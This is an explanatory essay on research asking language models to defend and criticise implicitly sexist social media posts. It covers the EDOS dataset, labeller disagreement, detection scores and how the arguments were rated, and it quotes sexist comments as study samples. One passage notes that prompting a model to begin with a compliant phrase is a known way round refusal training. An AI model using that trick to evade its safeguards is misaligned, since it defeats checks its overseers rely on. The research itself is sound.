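# Can language models morally justify sexist statements? The case of implicit sexism

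## What implicit sexism is, and what it means to defend it

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in answer to a written request. A user can ask one for a moral defence of a sexist remark, meaning an argument that the remark is acceptable because it honours a value such as loyalty or fairness. In *Adaptable Moral Stances of Large Language Models on Sexist Content*, Guo, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2024) asked eight models from 2023 both to defend and to criticise, on moral grounds, social media posts whose sexism is implicit. The study excluded explicit sexism because any defence of it is plainly malicious and because developers already train models to avoid writing one.

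The posts come from a collection named Explainable Detection of Online Sexism (EDOS). In *SemEval-2023 Task 10*, its creators, Kirk, Yin and colleagues (2023), define sexism as any abuse that targets women for their gender, alone or combined with another trait such as race or religion. They preferred "sexism" to "misogyny" because misogyny means expressions of hatred, and they also wanted to catch subtler prejudice.

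### Explicit and implicit sexism

The distinction between explicit and implicit sexism comes from research on abusive language in general. *Understanding Abuse* (Waseem, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) classifies abusive messages by whether they target a particular person or a whole group, and by how openly they do so. Explicit abuse, typically a slur, is unambiguous in its potential to be abusive. Implicit abuse does not immediately denote abuse, because sarcasm, ambiguous words or a lack of swearing obscure it. The paper compares this distinction to the one between denotation and connotation in linguistics, which is roughly the difference between a word's literal meaning and its social associations.

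The statement "I hate women", an example from Kirk and colleagues, is explicitly sexist and needs no interpretation. Implicit sexism, as Guo and colleagues use the term, works through indirect means such as negative stereotypes, sarcasm and patronising remarks. Another example from Kirk and colleagues relies on a stereotype: "Men and women's brains are wired different bro, that's just how it is". It is worded as a claim about biology, and the reader has to infer which sex is being portrayed as inferior, which is easy in a conversation about who should become an engineer.

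Sarcasm depends even more on the setting. Waseem and colleagues cite a comment praising someone's breathtaking intelligence, which looks kind out of context but was a reply to a beauty pageant contestant who had answered a question badly. Whether it is also sexist depends on whether the reader takes it as the stock joke that pretty women are stupid. Kirk and colleagues give an example of a patronising remark, in which a man says that his girlfriend keeps complaining about period pains and simply doesn't understand the medical science of getting rid of them.

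The line between implicit and explicit sexism is less clear in practice than in the definitions. Kirk and colleagues include the casual use of gendered slurs in "animosity", their category for implicit or subtle sexism, reasoning that the speaker does not mean to attack women. Guo and colleagues treated the whole category as implicit. Of their 2,140 posts, 910 (about 43%) use slurs in this way. Many of these would look explicit under the test of Waseem and colleagues, at least in their wording, although those researchers acknowledge that people also use abusive terms colloquially.

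### Hostile and benevolent sexism

Sexism can also be classified by the attitude behind a remark. *The Ambivalent Sexism Inventory* (Glick and Fiske, 1996) proposes that sexism has two components, hostile and benevolent. Hostile sexism is antipathy towards women. Benevolent sexism feels positive to the man who holds it. He sees women as pure, delicate and precious, and therefore in need of his protection. The two differ in tone, but people who score high on one tend to score high on the other.

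*Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament* (Khursheed, Sawkar and KhudaBukhsh, 2026) pairs hostile sexist beliefs with benevolent ones, then applies the pairs to parliamentary speeches on women's political rights. In the first pair, the hostile belief is that women need male authority, and the benevolent one is that men should protect them. In the second, the hostile belief is that men are more competent in public life, while the benevolent one is that women have a special moral sensitivity and a gift for nurture. In the third, which concerns love, women are seen either as manipulators or as the partners without whom men are incomplete. Both beliefs in each pair support much the same division of roles, but for different reasons.

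Benevolent sexism and implicit sexism overlap. Hostile sexism is easier to identify than benevolent sexism, especially for men, according to research that *Online Anti-sexist Speech* (2025) cites, and Kirk and colleagues classify sexist compliments as animosity. But "benevolent" describes an attitude and "implicit" describes how openly the words express it, so people can state benevolent sexism explicitly. Glick and Fiske's questionnaire, which UC San Diego reproduces, asks people how far they agree with sentences such as "Every man ought to have a woman he adores." In the House of Commons in 1894, a Mr Labouchere opposed giving the vote to any woman and declared himself an advocate of "the domestic angel doctrine".

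Benevolent sexism can also be indirect, as when a boss gives a woman the simpler or safer tasks, an example from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP). Hostility can be disguised, as in the sarcastic praise of the pageant contestant.

Supporters of women's rights also express benevolent sexism. Khursheed and colleagues used a language model to classify 2,942 speeches and found sexism in 21% of those that supported women's political representation, nearly all of it benevolent. The true share is probably higher, since the classifier missed about half of the cases that human annotators marked in a sample.

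### Six moral foundations

For their moral vocabulary Guo and colleagues turned to Moral Foundations Theory, which social and cultural psychologists have developed since 2004. On this theory, moral judgement everywhere grows out of a few intuitive concerns, which each culture weighs and elaborates in its own way. The original list had five. Atari, Haidt and colleagues, in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, used questionnaires from 25 populations to argue that one of the five, fairness, is really two, equality and proportionality. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, the sort of society that psychologists have mostly studied.) Their revised list runs:

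- Care: concern for the suffering of others, and the kindness that goes with it.
- Equality: equal treatment and equal outcomes for individuals.
- Proportionality: reward according to merit or contribution.
- Loyalty: standing by one's group and making sacrifices for it.
- Authority: deference to legitimate leaders and respect for tradition.
- Purity: aversion to whatever degrades or contaminates, and the wish to live in a more elevated or natural way.

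The split of fairness into Equality and Proportionality matters for sexism. One example in Kirk and colleagues' scheme calls male leadership in boardrooms a necessary evil because companies have to run efficiently. A critic will say this violates Equality, while a defender will probably appeal to Proportionality and talk about merit. The older list would have put both arguments under "fairness", making the disagreement hard to see.

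Psychologists still argue over how many moral foundations there are and how well they apply across cultures, but it matters more here that moral foundations theory is descriptive. It catalogues what people treat as moral, without implying that every appeal to a foundation is a good one. A defence of a sexist remark that cites Loyalty therefore shows, at most, that a recognisable moral concern lies behind the remark.

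### How a model comes to have both sides of the argument

Developers typically build a chat model in two stages. In the first, pre-training, they train the model on a huge amount of text, much of it from the web, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts well how a passage will continue. This procedure doesn't sort good arguments from bad ones. The web contains feminist criticism of the housewife ideal and sermons in praise of it, and a model that can predict both can also produce both.

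A second stage, alignment training, then shapes which text the model produces. Developers show the model examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning). They also have people compare or rate its answers, then train it further to make the preferred kind more likely (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They aim to make the model helpful, honest and harmless. These aims can conflict, and developers train the model to refuse requests where a helpful answer would do harm.

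Refusal training makes a model less likely to reproduce what it learnt earlier in response to some requests, but doesn't erase that material. It presumably works best on requests that resemble those developers anticipated. A request to defend "I hate women" is easy to recognise, while a request to defend traditional motherhood looks much like an essay question. Guo and colleagues therefore hypothesised that models would produce both condemnations and justifications of sexist views. Of the models they tested, only Anthropic's Claude 2 stood out for declining to defend the posts.

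### Denial, justification and perspective report

Guo and colleagues illustrate the moral dispute with the statement "A woman's most sacred duty is to be a homemaker and mother." The speaker then complains that modern career ambitions lead women away from this noble role. The tone is benevolent, and the speaker is fairly open about what women are expected to do, but doesn't say what follows for a woman who wants something else.

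People who "defend" such a remark may be doing quite different things, and everyday talk runs them together.

A denial holds that the remark is not sexist. The denier might argue that the speaker honours mothers, insults nobody, and never claims that women are incapable of other work. The disagreement is then about what counts as sexism. On Glick and Fiske's account, praise that confines women to a role is benevolent sexism. The denier has to reject that account or show that the remark does not confine women to a role, and the word "duty" makes the second option difficult.

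A justification holds that the unequal treatment or belief is morally right, and it can concede everything the denial disputes. It might accept that the remark gives women a duty it does not give men, and argue that this is right because raising children is holy work and a family survives only if its members put it before private ambition. Those are appeals to Purity and Loyalty, the two values that Guo and colleagues name on this side. The dispute is then over whether such values can oblige women to take on a role regardless of what each woman wants. One can grant that bringing up children is sacred and still ask why that obliges mothers but not fathers. Arguments of this type are far older than language models, and older than the word "sexism". In 1873, Earl Percy justified inequality between the sexes, without trying to deny it, when he told Parliament that man "was ordained to rule over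 the woman".

A perspective report explains why some people accept the remark, without endorsing it. An example is "Many who agree with the remark see motherhood as a calling, and feel the pressure to have a career as an attack on the family they owe their loyalty to." This is a claim about people, so we can check it by asking them. Its accuracy doesn't depend on whether the remark is defensible.

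Guo and colleagues present a criticism, based on Care and Equality, that the remark limits women's choices and discriminates against them in social roles. Under Care, one might add that the remark hurts women who cannot have children by implying that they have failed in their highest duty. Under Equality, the objection is that the remark assigns this duty by sex alone. These objections weigh against the justification but not against the perspective report, because a person can accept all of them and still think the report describes the remark's supporters correctly.

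In practice, a report can differ from a justification by only a few words. Removing "many who agree with it regard" turns the report into an argument for the remark.

The instructions in Guo and colleagues' experiment mix denying that a post is sexist, justifying it, and reporting the perspective of people who don't find it sexist. For a defence, they asked GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, to write a persuasive one-sentence argument beginning with the words "This sentence is not sexist because it aligns with moral values of". This wording denies that the post is sexist and gives the start of a justification as the reason. The inference is poor, since a rule can serve loyalty and discriminate by sex at the same time. The raters, however, judged whether the text helped them understand the moral values of those who believe the post is not sexist. That question suits a perspective report, so a text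 could score highly even if its denial was false and its justification bad.

Some of the posts the model had to defend were already defences of sexism. Of the 2,140 posts, 475 belong to Kirk and colleagues' category of "prejudiced discussion", which covers language that denies discrimination or justifies sexist treatment.

### Writing a defence and holding the view

A model that writes a defence of the sacred-duty remark when instructed to will also write a criticism of it when instructed to, much as a student in a debating contest argues the side assigned by a coin toss. The defence therefore shows that the model can argue for the remark, but does not prove that it believes in a maternal duty. Guo and colleagues go further and claim that language models have no inherent values at all. That claim is more disputable, and the argument here does not depend on it.

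Asking a model directly for its opinion reveals little more. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory. They also had the models write reference letters for male and female candidates, and checked the letters for gender-stereotyped wording. Models that scored higher for sexism on the questionnaire did not write more sexist letters; if anything, they wrote less sexist ones. Reversing the order of the answer options also made the models' answers markedly less consistent. Counting words in reference letters is a narrow measure of behaviour, but if a model's direct answers predict its behaviour this badly, an argument it writes on request is even weaker evidence of how it will behave.

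A refusal does not prove that a model is unprejudiced either. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes work by Bai and colleagues in which models such as GPT-4 largely refused to agree with stereotyped statements but still showed statistically significant "implicit bias", which was worst for race, followed by gender. In that work, "implicit" refers to a tendency in the model's own responses, which may never produce a sexist sentence, whereas implicit sexism is a feature of what somebody has said.

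## Evidence from labelling: why implicit sexism is harder to recognise

Guo and colleagues left out explicit sexism because any defence of it would be malicious and because models are trained against it. They also consider it easy to detect and counter, and they expected to learn less from defences of it because most people see it as plainly wrong.

The point about malice is too strong. A teacher or a moderator could ask for a perspective report on why some men cheer a violent threat and mean no harm. Guo and colleagues justify eliciting defences of implicit sexism in much the same way, arguing that people who understand a belief can respond to it better. The point about detection is empirical, and the EDOS labels offer a way to check it.

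### How people labelled the EDOS comments

EDOS holds 20,000 English comments from 2016 to 2018. Half come from Gab, a social network with many far-right users, and half from Reddit forums associated with groups such as pick-up artists and "incels", men who resent women for not wanting them. Abuse is rare in random samples of social media, so Kirk and colleagues used keywords and automatic scores to find comments that were likely to be sexist, which raised the sexist share to 24%.

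Three of 19 trained labellers, all women living in the UK, read each comment. They had to apply detailed written guidelines instead of their own sense of what is sexist. If the three disagreed on whether a comment was sexist, an expert decided.

Kirk and colleagues sorted the 4,854 sexist comments into four categories. Threats (443 comments) express a wish to harm women or encourage others to do so. Derogation (2,271) openly insults, demeans or dehumanises women. Animosity (1,665) covers subtler sexism, and Prejudiced Discussion (475) covers defences of sexism. These last two categories form Guo and colleagues' implicit set, EDOS-implicit, which makes up 44% of the sexist comments.

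The categories only roughly match the distinction between explicit and implicit sexism. Derogation includes negative generalisations about women's abilities, which can be hard to distinguish from the stereotypes under Animosity. Prejudiced Discussion includes the claim that women who show too much skin are to blame if they are raped, which most readers would consider explicit.

### Where the labellers disagreed

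Guo and colleagues found that the three labellers failed to agree on 45.1% of Animosity items and 51.2% of Prejudiced Discussion items. Within Animosity, the rate was 30.5% for casual slurs, 55.9% for condescending advice, 61.7% for gender stereotypes and 72.5% for backhanded compliments.

The overall rate of disagreement for Animosity is low because slurs make up more than half of the category. Among the other 755 comments, the labellers split on about 368 of the 596 stereotypes, 66 of the 91 compliments and 38 of the 68 pieces of advice. That makes 472 comments, or a little over 62%.

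It is unclear whether slurs belong in an implicit set. When one man calls another a "bitch" for complaining, the insult works only because the word for a contemptible person is a word for a woman, and a listener can miss that. But a keyword search will find the word. The low rate of disagreement may be partly due to the guidelines, which told labellers to count such words as sexist when they traditionally describe women. People without that rule seem less sure. *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices* (Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard, 2024) found that casual slurs and compliments were the two main sources of disagreement in a different collection of posts, from Twitter.

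A study of sexism that is hard to recognise would do better to report slurs separately. Without them, EDOS-implicit would shrink from 2,140 comments to 1,230, and the share on which the labellers disagreed would rise from about 46% to 58%.

Guo and colleagues calculated no rates for threats or derogation, so none of this shows that implicit sexism is harder to recognise than explicit sexism. Khan, Jhumka and Pergola (2025) come closest to making this comparison in *Explaining Matters*. They checked how often the three labellers chose the same subcategory, out of 11, for the 970 sexist comments in the EDOS test set, the part that the organisers held back for scoring.

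| Subcategory | Comments in test set | All three labels the same | All three labels different |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Threats** | | | |
| Threats of harm | 16 | 0% | 43.8% |
| Incitement to harm | 73 | 19.2% | 37% |
| **Derogation** | | | |
| Descriptive attacks | 205 | 17.6% | 28.3% |
| Aggressive and emotive attacks | 192 | 16.7% | 29.2% |
| Dehumanising attacks, sexual objectification | 57 | 17.5% | 47% |
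| **Animosity** | | | |
| Casual slurs | 182 | 33% | 18.7% |
| Gender stereotypes | 119 | 7.6% | 57.1% |
| Backhanded compliments | 18 | 0% | 83.3% |
| Condescending advice | 14 | 0% | 57.1% |
| **Prejudiced Discussion** | | | |
| Supporting mistreatment of individual women | 21 | 4.8% | 47.6% |
| Supporting systemic discrimination | 73 | 12.3% | 46.6% |

When these figures are pooled by category, the labellers were unanimous about equally often, on about 17% of the explicit comments and 18.5% of the implicit ones. When the slurs are excluded, however, unanimity on the implicit comments drops to 8%, and 55% of them have three different labels, against 32% of the explicit comments. Including the slurs therefore hides most of the difference between explicit and implicit sexism, at least as measured by labeller agreement.

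Agreement between labellers is an imperfect measure, because they can agree that a comment is sexist but disagree about which kind of sexism it is. None of the threats of harm in the test set received three matching labels, but the labellers are unlikely to have doubted that threatening women is sexist. They may have hesitated between a threat, an incitement and an aggressive attack. Several subcategories are also very small.

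### What the best classifiers missed

Kirk and colleagues' 2023 competition on EDOS gives a more direct comparison, this time for software. Most teams fine-tuned an existing language model, which means they trained it further on labelled EDOS comments. The ten best systems all misclassified the same 162 of the 4,000 test comments. About 100 of these were sexist comments that the systems labelled as not sexist.

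Of these misses, 41% were Animosity, 34% Derogation, 16% Prejudiced Discussion and 9% Threats. Kirk and colleagues had expected this pattern, since threats are usually worded explicitly and animosity often is not. But threats also make up only 9% of the sexist test comments. The order changes when the misses are divided by the size of each category. The misses make up about 17% of Prejudiced Discussion, 12% of Animosity, 10% of Threats and 7% of Derogation.

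In total, about 13% of the implicit comments and 8% of the explicit ones were missed. Guo and colleagues are right that implicit sexism is harder to recognise, but the gap is moderate, and threats were no easier to recognise than the average sexist comment. One explicit comment asked how one learns to choke a woman, and was apparently missed because it was worded as a question. The missed implicit comments included a joke about a smart car that won't start with the wife in the driving seat, and "STEM ain't hard, wamans can do it too!"

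### Language models as detectors

Before asking their eight models for arguments, Guo and colleagues asked them whether each EDOS-implicit comment was sexist, yes or no. They mixed in 1,000 comments that EDOS labels as not sexist. They scored the answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of comments flagged by the model that are labelled sexist, and recall is the share of comments labelled sexist that the model flags. F1 equals 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is low if either one is low. Guo and colleagues calculated F1 separately for the sexist and non-sexist comments, then averaged the two scores, giving more weight to the larger group.

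Of the eight models, all now of historical interest only, Mistral scored 0.88 and Zephyr 0.86, followed by GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2 at 0.76, Vicuna at 0.73, GPT4ALL-j at 0.63, Falcon at 0.59 and WizardLM at 0.53. Labelling every comment "sexist" would have scored about 0.55 on this mixture, which is higher than WizardLM's score.

The models did not always do worst on the comments that people disagreed about. Mistral recognised 82% of the stereotypes and of the backhanded compliments, and 80% of the slurs. As one would expect, GPT-3.5 recognised more of the slurs (75%) than of the compliments (68%), but its lowest score, 55%, was on comments supporting the mistreatment of individual women. Guo and colleagues did not run the same test on explicit comments, so their scores cannot show that implicit ones are harder to recognise.

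*When in Doubt, Consult* (Alajmi and Pergola, 2025) tested newer models on the whole EDOS test set, including explicit comments. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, given a simple instruction and no examples, scored 0.73. The winner of the 2023 competition had scored 0.87, and Khan and colleagues had since reached 0.88. Alajmi and Pergola's own system scored 0.92. It uses a small fine-tuned model to classify the comments on which that model has high confidence, and passes the rest to a larger model. The larger model generates arguments about each remaining comment from several roles, including a linguist, a lawyer, a victim of sexism and an ordinary person, and another model acts as judge.

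GPT-5.2's 0.73 does not show that it is worse at this than Mistral was in 2023, because the mixture of comments and the way of averaging are different. The score may also reflect a lack of information about the EDOS labelling rules rather than a failure to understand sexism. Fine-tuning teaches a model where the EDOS labellers draw the line, for instance that calling one particular woman stupid does not count, while a bare instruction leaves this out. Alajmi and Pergola's other tests fit this explanation. Adding formal definitions of sexism to the instructions for their six roles raised agreement with human labels by 0.10 to 0.14 in every role, from a level of about 0.45.

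They also report their system's F1 scores for naming the category of a comment already known to be sexist: 0.86 for Threats, 0.85 for Prejudiced Discussion, about 0.75 for Derogation, and only 0.52 for Animosity. Another version of the system did better on Animosity, at 0.66, but worse on Derogation. These results suggest that Guo and colleagues' two implicit categories are not equally difficult, although naming a category is a different task from noticing sexism.

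The other main benchmark is EXIST, a series of yearly competitions that began in 2021. The 2025 edition covered text, images and video in English and Spanish, as *Mario at EXIST 2025* (2025) explains. Systems had to identify whether a post was sexist, what its author intended and which type of sexism it contained. Intention matters because a woman describing how a colleague insulted her may repeat the insult word for word. The text part had more than 10,000 posts, according to *FHSTP@EXIST 2025 Benchmark* (2025). On the yes-or-no question, the best entry in the comparison by Alajmi and Pergola had an F1 of 0.82 for the sexist posts. Their own system scored slightly higher, and GPT-5.2 scored 0.70. EXIST does not separate explicit from implicit sexism, so these scores are weak evidence of which is harder to recognise.

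A newer test shows that two systems with similar scores can make opposite mistakes. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and had three native speakers of each dialect label them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.80 and the best comparable fine-tuned model 0.77. The fine-tuned models missed implicit and benevolent sexism, much as the EDOS systems had. GPT-5.6 Terra instead flagged too many comments as sexist, including religious advice on modest dress and neutral debate about gender roles. Including the labellers' definition of sexism in its instructions reduced this but did not stop it. These are mistakes only if the labellers were right.

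### What disagreement between labellers means

When trained labellers disagree about whether a compliment is sexist, one of them may have made a mistake. Two of the EDOS researchers reread 100 comments that all ten top systems had got wrong, and concluded that 24 of the labels were wrong. These comments were unusually hard, so the error rate for EDOS as a whole is presumably lower. Untrained labellers do much worse. Kirk and colleagues gave 200 test comments to 176 crowd workers, whose majority vote wrongly labelled 96% of the non-sexist comments as sexist, whereas the trained women's majority vote was right on 96% of all the comments.

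However, carelessness does not explain why labellers disagreed more about some kinds of sexism than others. The same women, following the same guidelines, disagreed on 30.5% of slurs and 72.5% of backhanded compliments. Bazaid and Zubiaga's labellers correctly labelled 98% of hidden test comments with an obvious answer, and they repeated their earlier answer 93% of the time when they saw a comment again in a later batch. They still disagreed on 34% of the collection.

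To measure the share of noise directly, Pandya and colleagues drew 100 disputed posts from their Twitter collection and had an expert decide whether each minority label was a mistake or a defensible view. The expert found 69% of the labels defensible. One disputed post called women "beautiful like flowers" and deserving of tender care, which a reader can take as kindness or as a claim that women are fragile. The test was lenient, since a label passed if somebody could give a sensible reason for it, but the result is still evidence against treating every minority label as an error.

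Missing context accounts for some of the rest. The EDOS labellers saw each comment without the conversation around it. Kirk and colleagues considered nine of the 24 faulty labels they found to be grey areas. Attacks on a single woman were particularly hard to label, because the speaker might be angry at her or might be using her to make a point about women. The surrounding thread would settle many such cases, but not the sacred-duty remark, because people who disagree about it already understand what it says.

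Labellers' own attitudes also affect what they call sexist. For *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes*, Jiang, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024) had 43 crowd workers in the UK relabel 1,600 comments, three quarters of them from EDOS, and fill in questionnaires about their beliefs. People who strongly favoured social hierarchy were less likely to call a comment sexist, and so were people with strong "neosexist" views, such as the belief that feminism has put men at a disadvantage. For each group, the odds of a "sexist" label were roughly a fifth of those for people with moderate scores. High scorers on authoritarianism labelled more comments sexist, but the very highest scorers showed no clear effect. The labeller's gender made no significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons.

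These results need some caution because the sample was small, at 43 people. Agreement among the crowd workers was also 0.02, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, which suggests a lot of noise. Still, random clicking would not explain why people who resent feminism see less sexism than others.

If labellers' attitudes shape their labels, one response is to treat every answer as valid and train models on the full distribution of answers. The EXIST organisers took a step towards this in 2023, when they had six people of varied age and gender label each post and scored systems on how well they predicted both the majority label and the split between labellers. The team that ranked first on the majority label ranked no higher than 14th on the split.

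Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024), in *Subjective Isms?*, object that this approach gives a sexist's opinion about sexism the same standing as everyone else's. They argue that how offended a person feels is an individual matter, which nobody else can correct, whereas a statement is sexist if it relies on a stereotype. Stereotypes belong to a culture, so researchers can observe and catalogue them. On their account, a man who finds "women need to be protected" charming is describing his own reaction, which doesn't change whether the statement contains a stereotype.

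They also explain the disagreement. Some stereotypes sound kind and others sound scientific, like the claim that evolution made women more nurturing, so people fail to notice them. Labellers who haven't experienced sexism may be unable to recognise it. People also avoid calling statements they agree with "sexist", because they don't want the word applied to themselves. This is a serious objection to deciding by vote whether a statement is sexist. If most people in a society share a stereotype, few of them will label it sexist, so the more widely a stereotype is held, the less sexist a vote would rate it.

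The distinction also raises a doubt about some recent work on EXIST that uses physiological data to measure how people perceive sexism. If Cercas Curry and colleagues are right, such data is at best evidence that someone was offended. *Human-Centered Multimodal Fusion for Sexism Detection in Memes* (2026) reports that six labellers per meme reached an agreement of only 0.28 on whether it was sexist. Agreement was lowest, at 0.10, for misogyny and non-sexual violence, which one would expect to be among the more explicit types. The researchers turned to eye-tracking, heart rate and brain signals for a more objective measure of perception. Physiological data was also the theme of EXIST 2026, for which *AI Wizards at EXIST 2026* (2026) describes an entry.

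Their own position has a weakness, though, because they hold that culture determines what is sexist but admit that cultural norms are unclear in borderline cases and change over time. Most of the comments that divide labellers are borderline cases of this kind. Kirk and colleagues wrote strict guidelines to keep personal opinion out of the labelling, yet they concede that people may legitimately disagree about what counts as sexist. Experience of being a woman does not settle these disagreements either, since all the EDOS labellers were women and they still split on nearly three quarters of the backhanded compliments.

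The Arabic comments on modest dress show the difficulty. The labellers belonged to the culture, and the majority did not find the advice sexist. If culture decides what counts as sexist, they should be able to tell. But the advice also tells women how to behave because they are women, which is what Cercas Curry and colleagues mean by a stereotype. One could object that two of the three labellers for each dialect were men, or that all of them had absorbed the norm they were judging. That objection may be correct, but making it means judging the culture by an outside standard.

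Part of the trouble is that "sexist" both describes a statement and condemns it. A labeller may see that a comment gives women a role it does not give men, but answer "not sexist" because she thinks the role is right. Another may give the same answer because she sees no such role in the comment. The first is in effect justifying the comment and the second is denying that it assigns the role, but both answers get the same yes-or-no label. Cercas Curry and colleagues recommend that labellers mark offence and sexism separately. Asking separately whether a comment assigns roles by sex and whether doing so is wrong would also help, by distinguishing justification from denial.

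This affects how to read the "not sexist" arguments that Guo and colleagues later collected. For about 46% of the EDOS-implicit comments, at least one of the three trained labellers had apparently judged the comment not sexist herself.

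## Experiments that ask models to attack and defend the same post

Such disagreement leaves room for an argument on either side. In their main experiment, Guo and colleagues gave each of the 2,140 comments to eight models twice, asking once for an argument that the comment was sexist (a criticism) and once for an argument that it was not (a defence). This yields about 34,000 short arguments.

### Choosing the models

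Guo and colleagues started with 14 models, tried each on 50 posts, and kept the eight that gave usable arguments for both sides. They also tested these eight as detectors. Anyone could download all of them except GPT-3.5, which ran only on OpenAI's servers.

Claude 2, which declined to defend the posts, was one of the six models left out of the study. The other five were probably too weak for the task. A file of trial outputs called *bloomz v1*, which the study's first author apparently posted online, has 52 pairs of answers from BLOOMZ, an open multilingual model from 2022. In 34 of the 52 defences, BLOOMZ merely asserts that the text is not sexist because it aligns with care, with some other value, or with all six foundations at once. One of these cites the "moral values of feminism". Most of the other 18 define Moral Foundations Theory, repeat the instructions, or read like another social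 media post. None of the defences explains how a post serves the value it names, and the criticisms are no better. If the file comes from preparatory work for the study, BLOOMZ was left out because it couldn't argue for either side.

Guo and colleagues report that all eight models could both criticise and defend the posts, but only models that had already shown this ability were selected. The more informative result is that eight of the 14 models tested could do both. Of the six that failed, one refused and some of the others, perhaps all, lacked the skill.

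Some of the eight models are also related. Vicuna and WizardLM are versions of Meta's LLaMA models that other groups trained further, and Zephyr is a version of Mistral. Vicuna, WizardLM, Zephyr and GPT4ALL-j all learnt partly from text written by OpenAI's chat models. If the eight models produce similar defences, that is weaker evidence of a general ability than it would be if they were unrelated.

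Excluding a model that refuses also means that its skill isn't measured. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) compares 15 recent models on several tests, one of which asks for persuasive paragraphs in support of false claims. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 declined 84% of these requests, the highest share of any model. Models that declined more often scored lower, but when the researchers counted only the paragraphs that did support the false claim, the models that declined most seemed to be the most persuasive. Claude 2 refused to defend the posts in the trial by Guo and colleagues, so the trial can't show how strong its defences would have been.

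### What the paired prompts allowed a model to say

Pairing the requests was a good choice. The same model criticises and defends each post, so a gap between the criticisms and defences can't come from differences in the models or posts used for each side.

Each request specified how the one-sentence argument should begin. A defence had to call the post "not sexist" because it "aligns with moral values of" some kind. In the BLOOMZ trial, a criticism had to open with "This sentence is sexist because it violates the moral foundations of". BLOOMZ was also asked for two sentences instead of one, with emphasis on justifying its argument, but it never gave a justification.

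Fixed openings make it easy to compare thousands of answers and search them for the values they cite. But they also require every defence to deny that the post is sexist, so a model can't concede the sexism and justify it, or neutrally describe the perspective behind the post. The experiment therefore shows that models can deny sexism and cite a moral value in support. It is much weaker evidence of whether they can justify unequal treatment, although a model that can defend a post by denial can probably do that too.

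The fixed opening may also have made the eight models refuse less often. People who try to get around a chat model's refusal training often tell it to begin with a phrase that complies with the request, because the model tends to continue as it started.

The openings also create a less obvious problem for the criticisms. A remark can violate Care without being sexist, as a cruel joke about a bald man does. Of the six values, only Equality comes close to what "sexist" means. So both openings require a conclusion that the named value usually can't establish by itself. The criticisms look sounder largely because most of these posts are sexist.

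### What the human raters found

Six people, who all either co-wrote the study or were close to the project, rated 600 pairs. They judged whether each text was comprehensible, relevant to the post, and helpful for understanding the moral values of people who hold the view it argued for. Guo and colleagues conclude that all eight models wrote comprehensible and relevant text.

The raters found the defences at least somewhat helpful in 78% to 94% of cases, depending on the model. For seven of the eight models, they found defences at least somewhat helpful more often than criticisms. This is surprising, since one would expect a sexist post to be easier to criticise than to defend. They rated defences "very helpful" more often than criticisms for only three models.

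The raters' prior knowledge may explain both results. A researcher who studies sexism hardly needs a model to explain what is wrong with telling women to stay at home, so even a good criticism adds little. But a clumsy defence may mention a motive that the researcher had not considered, which is enough for a rating of "somewhat helpful". A rating of "very helpful" presumably requires a text to be good as well as unfamiliar, and the defences lost most of their lead at that rating. Guo and colleagues did not test this explanation. They could have recruited some raters who don't see the posts as sexist, since those raters would find the criticisms less familiar than the defences.

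Small differences between the eight models mean little here. If each model supplied an equal share of the 600 pairs, its percentages are based on 75 pairs, and a figure of 78% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

The raters may have been generous because they were close to the project, but a bigger problem is that they were judging an account of other people's values. Six researchers can find a defence illuminating even if it is wrong about the people it describes. A man who says that women belong at home may care about loyalty to the family, but he may also be angry about his divorce or repeating a joke. A model asked to argue from six named moral values will never offer those last two explanations. The people who hold the view can best judge whether a defence captures their reasons. Until someone asks them, "helpful" means only that the text gave a researcher a plausible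 account of such a person.

### GPT-4's ratings and the non-sexist posts

Guo and colleagues also had GPT-4, OpenAI's successor to GPT-3.5, rate the arguments. It too rated the arguments from all eight models as comprehensible and relevant.

AI judges can be unreliable. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) tested three as graders of pairs of opposing arguments. Cohere's Command A rated its own pairs about 13 percentage points more even-handed than the other two judges did, and it seemed to read the scale for refusals backwards. The judges from Google and OpenAI showed almost no favouritism towards their own text, yet one called 86% of the pairs even-handed and the other 97%. All three agreed on which topics were worst and which side got the better treatment. By analogy, GPT-4's absolute scores deserve less trust than comparisons between them.

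The most useful of these comparisons involves 100 posts that were not sexist, which Guo and colleagues also had the models attack and defend. This helps to separate two explanations for why a criticism might score higher than a defence. The post may really be sexist, so the facts support the criticism. Or it may be easier to call a text sexist than to defend it, whatever the text says. If the second explanation is right, criticisms should also score higher on posts that are not sexist.

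GPT-3.5's criticisms scored higher for relevance than its defences on the sexist posts (88.9 against 74.3), but lower on the non-sexist posts (84.7 against 87.5). None of the other seven models showed this reversal. Their results fit the idea that calling a text sexist is inherently easier than defending it, but GPT-3.5's results count against that idea.

The 2.8-point lead for defences on the non-sexist posts is too small to mean much with only 100 posts. But the criticisms lost the 14.6-point lead they had on the sexist posts, which should not happen if the advantage lay in the task itself. Most of the change came from the defences, which gained 13.2 points when they had less to excuse, while the criticisms lost only 4.2. GPT-3.5's accusations against non-sexist posts were therefore almost as relevant as those against sexist posts. Relevance is a lenient standard, since an accusation can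 address what a post says and still be false. Even so, the result supports a weaker version of the claim, that the quality of an accusation depends less on the post than the quality of a defence does.

The fixed opening may be part of the reason. If the 100 posts came from EDOS, as the non-sexist posts in the detection test did, many will be crude, because Kirk and colleagues had searched for comments likely to be sexist. A crude post often violates Care, whoever it is about. A model that has to complete "sexist because it violates" can then correctly name a violation, even though the post is not sexist.

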